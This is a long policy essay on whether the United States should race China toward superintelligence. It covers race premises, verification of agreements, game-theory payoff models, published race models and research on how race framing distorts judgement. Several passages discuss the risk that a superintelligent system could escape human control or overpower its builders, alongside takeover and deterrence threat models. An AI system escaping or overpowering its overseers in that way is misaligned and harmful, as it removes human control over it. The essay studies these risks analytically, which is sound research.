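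1. China is racing for the same goal, AGI or superintelligence.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. Whoever leads gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
4. The winner keeps control of what it builds.
5. Nobody could check whether China was keeping an agreement to slow down.

A supporter of racing doesn't have to be certain of any of these five premises. Even a one-in-five chance that a hostile state comes to dominate the world would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. But the doubts add up, so someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 33% sure that all five are true.

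### Is China racing, and would it stop?

Some Chinese companies clearly want to build superintelligence. In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a road map towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute cited the announcement in arguing against a pause.

The case that China's government is racing is weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as letting the wish to reach AGI first drive one's decisions about advanced AI. They find little sign of it in the United States or China, because governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still move between countries, and developers give away many leading models. Rendall and colleagues add that neither side has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Low government spending is poor evidence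 that a country isn't racing, though, because American companies have built the most advanced models mostly with private money. A Chinese company could also reach superintelligence first without Beijing planning it.

The two countries may also want different things. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cites evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models while China concentrates on getting existing AI into wide use. What China's leaders believe is a separate question and harder to answer.

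Whether China would slow down if America did is mostly guesswork, since America has never tried it. A country that is behind has an obvious motive to keep going when the leader pauses. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel considers the competition unavoidable and the prospects for real cooperation with Beijing very limited.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that China's choice depends partly on America's, much as in a security dilemma. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese companies directly, to the extent that they catch up by copying. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A company that relies on distillation has less to learn from when the leader stops producing better models. America would therefore lose less ground to China during a pause, but it would probably still lose some, because a company with enough chips and talent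 can make discoveries of its own.

### What a lead is worth

On public measures, the American lead is small. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that, on a test in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures cover only models that outsiders can examine, so a company with a much stronger unreleased model could be further ahead.

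Supporters of racing can fairly say that a one-year pause would erase a seven-month lead. But that lead is also much smaller than the one America would need to dominate China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining AI's progress as a series of numbered levels. The racing argument tends to rest on the assumption that at some level a country can dominate a rival one level behind. They think it more plausible that, to dominate, a country would need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15.

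*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what a decisive military advantage from AI would require. AI would have to improve extremely fast, or other states would keep up. It would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. And the rival would have to notice too late to interfere with a cyberattack, or even a missile strike, on a data centre.

Theft makes a long lead even less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a general belief that AI companies' security is at level two or three on a five-point scale, levels at which a well-resourced state can steal a model. If China can steal American models, faster American development also speeds up China's progress.

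The best reply is that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a few months' lead might turn into an enormous one. The premise depends on this possibility, and nobody knows how likely it is. Progress might slow as the easy improvements run out, or the follower might start the same process a few months later.

### Keeping control

A country gains little from winning the race if it then loses control of its AI. Supporters of racing have two serious answers. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to align them, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Capable systems might also do much of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind expects AI to help people supervise AI. If safety research depends on more capable AI, a pause in development would delay it too.

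Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present these arguments fairly but dispute them. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before more dangerous ones replace them. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its alignment plan in 2024, and reportedly never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

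Katzke and Futerman identify a tension in the racing argument: the more confident someone is that superintelligence would let America dominate China, the more they should worry about America losing control of it. A system that could overpower a nuclear state's armed forces could presumably also overpower the people who built it. And it would provide a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave people the least time to learn to control it.

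Even if people keep control of such a system, an American victory might benefit only a handful of Americans. Whoever commanded the system would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

### Checking an agreement

Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing, thinks any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and that there is "no pause button" (quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post).

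Verification refers to the technical and legal means by which one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping it. It is difficult even for ordinary weapons. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the country being inspected. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argued that this is easier when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

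AI in general has neither feature. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence might have both. With current methods it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence. A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, *Verification for International AI Governance*, also concluded that states could check some agreements on large-scale AI development, though some of the verification technology still needs work.

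Checking an agreement looks more feasible over the next few years than in the long run. Satellites can measure a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many scattered sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. The claim that nobody could check an agreement therefore looks too strong today but may become true later, which is an argument for negotiating soon.

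States could also try to stop each other without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study, partly because it might give states more time. But attacking data centres could start a war, and it would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms.

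### A worked game

Game theory can show how much trust an agreement would need. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, and otherwise prefers to hunt the hare.

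Supporters of racing usually treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worthless unless somebody can enforce it. Whether they are right depends on the payoffs. In an invented example, each country gets 10 for winning alone, −20 for losing, 3 if both hold back and −100 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither country races, *q* if one does and 2*q* if both do. If both race and no catastrophe follows, each has an even chance of winning.

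On average, a country then gets:

- 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q* if it races alone
- −20(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = −20 − 80*q* if it holds back while its rival races
- −5(1 − 2*q*) − 200*q* = −5 − 190*q* if both race (−5 is the average of 10 and −20)
- 3 if both hold back

If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 10 − 110*q* is more than 3, so *q* must be below 7/110, or 6.4%. If the rival races, racing is better only when −5 − 190*q* is more than −20 − 80*q*, so *q* must be below 15/110, or 13.6%.

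Below 6.4%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. Between 6.4% and 13.6%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to do whatever the other does and both prefer mutual restraint. Above 13.6%, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races. The table gives one example of each case.

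| *q* | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | 3 | −10.7 | −22.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | −1 | 3 | −24 | −28 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | −12 | 3 | −43 | −36 | Restraint is better whatever the rival does |

The three rows differ only in the chance of catastrophe. The rivalry is equally bitter and defeat equally bad in all of them. Leaders can't observe that chance, so in practice a leader's belief about it determines which game they are playing. The officials in IST's survey disagreed widely about the chance of mass death from AI. That chance is different from *q*, but an equally wide disagreement about *q* could easily put two officials from the same department in different games.

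One unworried leader is enough to start a race. If one leader believes *q* is 3% and the other believes it is 10%, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will race in response, despite preferring mutual restraint. Two leaders who both believe it is 10% can also end up racing if each thinks the other is unworried, which is the same common knowledge problem that backbenchers face.

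The game also shows how good verification would have to be. In the stag hunt, a leader should hold back if they are confident enough that the rival will too. They need to be 91% confident when *q* is 7%, 50% confident when it is 10%, and only 9% confident when it is 13%. Leaders who are barely worried about catastrophe will therefore demand nearly perfect inspections, but they could accept a treaty with large gaps if they became very worried.

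#### How far the thresholds move

Different payoffs give different thresholds, according to two formulas:

upper limit of the prisoner's dilemma = (victory − restraint) ÷ (victory − catastrophe)

upper limit of the stag hunt = (victory − defeat) ÷ (2 × (victory − catastrophe))

| Change to the payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma below | Restraint always better above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13.6% |
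| Catastrophe costs 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Catastrophe costs 50 | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| Defeat is worth −60 | 6.4% | 31.8% |
| Victory is worth 20 | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 8 | 1.8% | 13.6% |

The thresholds depend heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. Someone who counts future generations might think extinction is far more than ten times as bad as victory is good, so even a 2% risk would be too much for them. A leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing in their own lifetime might value victory highly enough to accept a much higher risk.

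Making defeat worse has no effect on the 6.4% threshold, because a country whose rival is holding back doesn't face defeat. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same result with a similar game, in which a Chinese victory, however terrible, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a worse defeat does make trust harder. If defeat is worth −60 and *q* is 10%, a leader needs to be 86% confident that the rival will hold back, instead of 50%. Speeches about the horrors of losing therefore raise the standard that verification has to meet. Making mutual restraint more valuable, for example by sharing the benefits of safer kinds of AI, lowers that standard.

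The results also depend on the assumption that a second racer doubles the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is *q* whether one country races or both do, then racing is always better once the rival is racing, because holding back would not reduce the risk and would give up the chance to influence the outcome. Much of the disagreement is about whether a second racer adds danger. Someone who thinks China will build superintelligence anyway has to ask whether an American race would make a catastrophe more likely or only change who causes it.

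### What the published models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the earliest of the well-known models. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

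1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams that are only half as hostile. Surprisingly, if the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks. This complicates verification, since inspectors who check that a rival is holding back may also learn how close it is. However, the teams in this model can't agree to stop, and sharing information might reduce their enmity.

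Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and restraint a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the country that held back gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. This fits their conclusion that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, but that conclusion depends largely on assuming that racing alone is worth so little.

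Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They first lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. Racing is now better only if the rival also races, and if the rival holds back, both choices are worth the same. Had they lowered racing alone to 3.5, the dilemma would have remained. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order depends on a judgement that a supporter of racing would reject.

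The RAND model makes the disputed quantities explicit. According to Abraham and colleagues, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* is the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of getting it second, *c* the shared cost of reckless development, and *x* the chance that a cautious country still wins against a reckless one. If the left side is smaller, mutual restraint becomes stable, as in a stag hunt. Their version with repeated rounds adds something the other models leave out. While AGI is far away, the threat of future retaliation and the steady profits from ordinary AI can sustain restraint. As it gets closer, the value of getting there first matters more and restraint becomes harder to keep up.

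Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium between a frontrunner and a laggard, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the two countries are level and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each country should pause whatever the other does. When one country is ahead, the frontrunner may prefer to pause while the laggard keeps racing for a chance to overtake, which is very close to what opponents of a pause fear.

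In this model, a country that pauses can still win later, without risk. Restraint therefore gives each side a good chance of the same prize, which is an optimistic view of a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but one of their examples is Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked 16 months before the paper. Two of the paper's seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Leonard Dung contributed to this paper, to *Against racing to AGI* and to the article by Rendall and colleagues, so the three are not independent.

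In all the models, a high enough risk of catastrophe makes restraint possible even between rivals who care only about themselves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. This refutes the claim that self-interest always requires racing, but the models cannot show that the actual risk is high enough to make restraint possible.

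### The best case for racing

*The Manhattan Trap* opposes racing, but it includes an example of how a careful leader might choose to race. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. If American leaders consider those outcomes equally bad, they should go ahead, since a 10% chance of disaster is better than 20%. They could reach this conclusion even if they were quite frightened of AI.

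Racing could even help safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to work on alignment. A country seven months ahead can stop for seven months before its rival draws level, or work at half speed for fourteen, whereas a country level with its rival falls behind as soon as it slows down. Drexel also thinks near-equality with an uncooperative China is hazardous. He believes that China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, and that spreading American AI may therefore do more good than negotiating limited safety agreements.

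The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because when the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is more careful the further ahead it is. In the worked game, if a comfortable lead halved the danger of racing alone, a country could race against a restrained rival up to a *q* of 12.7% instead of 6.4%.

It is unclear how a country would get such a lead and whether it would use it for safety work. A country that cuts safety work to get ahead gives up research time now in the hope of regaining it later, when the systems are more dangerous. It could instead widen the gap by restricting its rival's access to chips, which need not make its own developers less careful. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it.

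When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, American companies were still ahead, so his call was a small, rough test of whether the US would use its lead to slow down. Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax. A supporter of racing could answer that the dangerous stage hadn't arrived, but people can say that at every stage, so a plan to slow down later needs to specify in advance what would trigger it.

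In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to avoid choosing between racing and restraint. They recommend preparing for dangerous developments however fast AI progresses, for instance by making the AI industry more resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If this reduced how much America could lose by coming second, it would make restraint less frightening.

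#### The Pentagon's strategy

The American military has stated the case for speed directly. In a strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". The strategy tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law, and the possible barriers include testing and certification. Its seven leading projects range from AI agents that help plan and carry out attacks to a system that gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

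The best argument for this is that armed forces have often lost people because new equipment reached them too late. An imperfect system that helps a unit find supplies or spot a missile may save many more people than its errors kill. The strategy also uses AI that companies have already released, so stopping these projects would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. A general could support all of them and also favour a treaty against superintelligence.

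But the strategy doesn't estimate either of the risks it compares. It requires metrics for speed, use and effect on missions, and its unclassified text includes none for alignment. Thirty days is very little time to find out how a new model fails, particularly in weapons. The text doesn't define "alignment" either, and in a large bureaucracy the word can also mean getting every office to agree. Officers may therefore disagree about whether they have been told to tolerate AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or only to stop waiting for every office's approval.

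## What race framing does to judgement

A race framing distorts judgement only if it leads people to beliefs or choices that a plain description of the same facts would not. Critics think it can make leaders care more about being ahead than about how things turn out, overestimate the rival, distrust its offers, treat cautious colleagues as disloyal, or decide too quickly. There is evidence on each of these effects, but most of it concerns subjects other than AI, and much of it comes from members of the public rather than policymakers.

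The political scientist Robert Jervis described the general problem in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. A leader whose rival is arming can explain this in two ways. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious and will push harder if it sees weakness, while in the spiral model it is frightened and will arm further if it sees strength. The same weapons are consistent with both, but Jervis found that leaders tend to settle on one explanation early and fit later evidence into it. They also see the rival as more united and calculating than it is, and assume it knows they mean no harm, so they conclude that its arming must be aggressive.

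The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the result of a security dilemma as a "tightening spiral of hostility" that leaves neither side better off. A race framing effectively commits policymakers to the deterrence model in advance. That model is sometimes right, as it was when Britain tried to reassure Germany in the 1930s and Hitler took advantage.

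### Caring about being ahead

In an experiment that the political scientists Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim reported in 2017, some Americans preferred a trade policy that helped America and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both. These were mainly people who saw trade as a contest between countries. An official who saw AI the same way might judge a safety rule by which country it slows more, and pay less attention to whether it prevents accidents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a race mindset makes major powers wary of binding limits for this reason.

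Opinion polling provides weak evidence of the same thing. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. But great powers have more freedom of action to lose in any agreement, so Chinese and American respondents might have answered this way without any race framing.

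The best-known experiments on competitive language use the prisoner's dilemma. In work published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play seven rounds for real money. Half heard it called the "Community Game" and half the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were identical, but roughly two-thirds cooperated under the first name and one-third under the second. People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions were useless. An experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions, had similar results.

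Later experiments found smaller effects. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists 11 studies of this kind. The gap in cooperation was 34.6 percentage points in Liberman's study, which had 48 participants, but 18.5 in one with 448 and 10.7 in another with 204. Three small studies found less cooperation under the name "Community", and *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that people contributed more to a common pot when the game was named after Wall Street. The original result was probably exaggerated, as striking results from small studies often are.

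The game's name seems to matter mainly because it changes what players expect of each other. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) found that the gap in cooperation vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own choice, or when the players moved one after the other. If the friendlier name had made people want to cooperate, it should have had some effect in those versions too.

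These games therefore suggest that the danger of race language is that it may lead each government to expect the other to race. They give little support to the idea that it changes what leaders want. In a stag hunt, expecting the other side to race is enough to make racing the better choice. Verification might weaken this effect by letting each government see what its rival is doing. International language is not necessarily harmful. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when they believed the game represented "international negotiations" than when they believed it represented "economic bargaining".

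### Overestimating the rival

Many Americans think China is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. On public measures, the best American models had been several months ahead of China's.

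Differences between the parties don't fit very well with the idea that race framing makes people overestimate China. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call American leadership in AI extremely or very important (54% against 34%), but less likely to think China was ahead (30% against 43%). If wanting to win the race made people overestimate China, Republicans should have been more likely than Democrats to think it was ahead.

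The misperception dates back to at least 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 45% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average, while 36% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. About one person in ten thought American research was the best in the world. On a scale from 0 to 3, China's average rating was 0.08 points higher than America's.

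A country's strength may also make its rivals look more threatening. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Caleb Pomeroy finds that people who feel their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling, which makes them overestimate threats. His evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. If this applies to AI, a speech about American dominance could make officials more afraid of China.

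#### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American leaders made a much larger mistake about a rival. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate, with very little direct evidence, how many such missiles the Soviets would build.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
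|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The early estimates were largely of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. But the Soviet Union had decided to build few of its first missiles, which were enormous and slow to fuel, and to wait for a better design. The premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

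John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and satellite photographs soon confirmed this. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, which many historians regard as partly an attempt to make up for Soviet weakness.

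The episode shows how an imaginary lead can contribute to a real arms race. It is unclear how much the race framing caused the mistake, because Soviet secrecy and boasting could have misled people who never thought in those terms. In the mid-1960s, while the two countries were still competing, American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would build missiles. Many officials may also have underestimated China's progress in AI, as the alarm in Washington over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 suggests.

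Better information corrected the missile estimates within about three years. A similar mistake about AI might last longer, because AI abilities are harder to count than missiles.

### Distrusting the rival's offers

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In a study from the 1980s, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for large, mutual cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of pedestrians thought it would favour the United States or be even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

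Some of this discount is sensible. A rival presumably prefers its own proposal to the alternatives, and it may know about loopholes that the other side has missed. In a strictly zero-sum contest, the suspicion would be entirely justified. But an official who wrongly sees AI as a zero-sum contest may take Beijing's interest in an agreement as a reason to refuse it, even if the agreement would protect both countries from a catastrophe.

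Discussing an offer in a group doesn't seem to help much. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments on biases of this sort and found that groups were just as prone to them as individuals, whether or not the group had a leader. Diverse groups did no better. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which everyone sees the same AI agreement but some are told it came from Washington and others that it came from Beijing, though this would be cheap to run.

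#### Imagining the other side's view

Diplomats often recommend looking at a dispute through the rival's eyes, but the evidence that this helps with the mistakes Jervis described is mixed. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2024. They found thinking typical of the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other country's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but often made them favour escalation. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American and Chinese misperceptions published by the US military, also warns that perspective-taking carries risks.

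Someone who imagines how Beijing sees an American military build-up may conclude that Beijing feels threatened and should be reassured, or that Beijing is about to retaliate and America should prepare.

Reminding people of facts that should calm them doesn't work reliably either. Bell and Quek prompted respondents to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and how each side's fears feed the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat between the two countries.

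Perspective-taking had better results when people were considering a treaty. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, nearly 5,000 Americans evaluated a hypothetical agreement on climate change or nuclear proliferation, some after considering the view of China's or India's leader. Considering the leader's view increased support for agreements, although partisanship weakened the effect. A briefer might therefore do better to ask what Beijing would want from a particular agreement than what it thinks of American AI.

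### When caution looks disloyal

In a contest with an enemy, someone who argues for slowing down can appear to be helping the other side. The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he and other government advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Five years later the government stripped him of his security clearance. The final decision rested on his association with communists and his lies to security officers, but the charges had also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Scientists considering dissent could hardly have missed that he had been charged partly over his technical advice.

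Race language could change what governments do by keeping cautious advisers quiet, even if it changes no adviser's mind. Kertzer and three colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their foreign policy advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after allowing for the president's own views. Nobody seems to have measured whether race language keeps cautious advisers quiet. The closest evidence on AI is testimony that some officials wanted to do more about safety but were afraid of getting ahead of Trump. Their fear might have had little to do with China.

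Caution may be more popular with voters than politicians suppose. In the April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters who had to choose preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead as a result. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll with similar results, although an alliance of actors, musicians and writers who feel threatened by AI commissioned it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found 59% to 78% support for federal oversight of advanced AI across eight different wordings. Support was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, which counts slightly against the idea that mentioning national security is the best way to win people over.

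Forced-choice polls can't show how voters would react to an actual Chinese breakthrough, but politicians who assume that the public demands victory may be wrong. Kertzer and colleagues used surveys from 2004 to 2024 to compare what 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite believed about public opinion with the answers of 13,687 ordinary Americans. The elites consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was.

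### Deadlines

A race also implies that there is no time to think. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, intuitive judgement favours standing firm and retaliating, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They support this with an experiment in which people answered under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, the language of American leaders in the Cold War, and a case study of Reagan. Only the experiment tests whether haste changes choices. In the other three, people who already favoured force might have been less interested in deliberating.

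Speed is sometimes necessary, as when a government has to respond to a cyberattack in progress. Race framing does harm when it leads officials to act on a deadline that the facts don't impose, or to keep to one after the reason for it has gone.

A small pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, used an extreme version of this position with 42 people recruited through a chat channel for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half of them imagined being the president of the United States and learning that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself, and that China would give the system control of its military within days or weeks. No better intelligence would arrive in time, and advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. All 42 participants then estimated the chances of several forms of cooperation over the next 100 years.

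| Form of US-China cooperation | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The people who had read the scenario thought all four cooperative outcomes more likely than the others did. A combined test put the probability of a result like this arising by chance at 4%, which is weak evidence from so few people. They were predicting cooperation, and may not have wanted it any more than the others did. Of those who had read the scenario, 38%, or about eight people, authorised the strike. No version gave the president six months to decide, so the deadline's effect on that choice is unknown.

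### The 2018 experiment on AI race messages

The most direct experiment on how Americans respond to AI race messages is part of the 2018 GovAI survey. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the full wording. Zhang and Dafoe told all 2,000 respondents that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. They then randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

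- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalist text said that some military and industry leaders wanted far more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo, by a senior official at the National Security Council, which said that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" put it on a path to "getting there first".
- The arms-race-risk text warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control. This could lead to catastrophic accidents, such as a rapid escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
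- The common-humanity text gave the same warning about accidents, but ended with Stephen Hawking. Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The figures below come from the published weighted percentages, and the averages exclude "I don't know" answers.

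| Text | People | Agree: invest more | Average | Agree: cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.44 |
| Arms-race risk | 493 | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Only the arms-race-risk text clearly changed opinion, and only on military investment. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more investment "by 27%", which could mean 27% of the average score or 0.27 points on the scale. The averages above fell by 0.19 points, which is 31% of the control group's score, so the reported figure looks more like a percentage, though it doesn't match exactly. The additional analysis in GovAI's *Appendix C* has no table of effects that would show which is meant.

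Even if the 27% figure is correct, it makes the drop look larger than it was, because zero on this scale is only a label for "neither agree nor disagree". If the same answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.62 to 3.43, or about 5%. The share of people who agreed with more investment fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

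The result could also be partly luck. If the text had no effect, a difference this large would appear slightly under 2% of the time. But with three texts and two statements, the chance that at least one of the six comparisons would look this strong is roughly 10%. It is also odd that the common-humanity text had no effect on military investment, since it contained an identically worded warning about accidents. Perhaps Musk's prediction of a world war explains the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the fear.

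The nationalist text did not increase support for military investment, and average support was slightly lower. This is poor evidence that race framing is harmless, because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning. Both statements also mentioned the arms race. The experiment therefore tested only how further arguments affect people who have already heard the framing.

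Many respondents also saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05 overall, and −0.12 among those who had read the arms-race-risk text.

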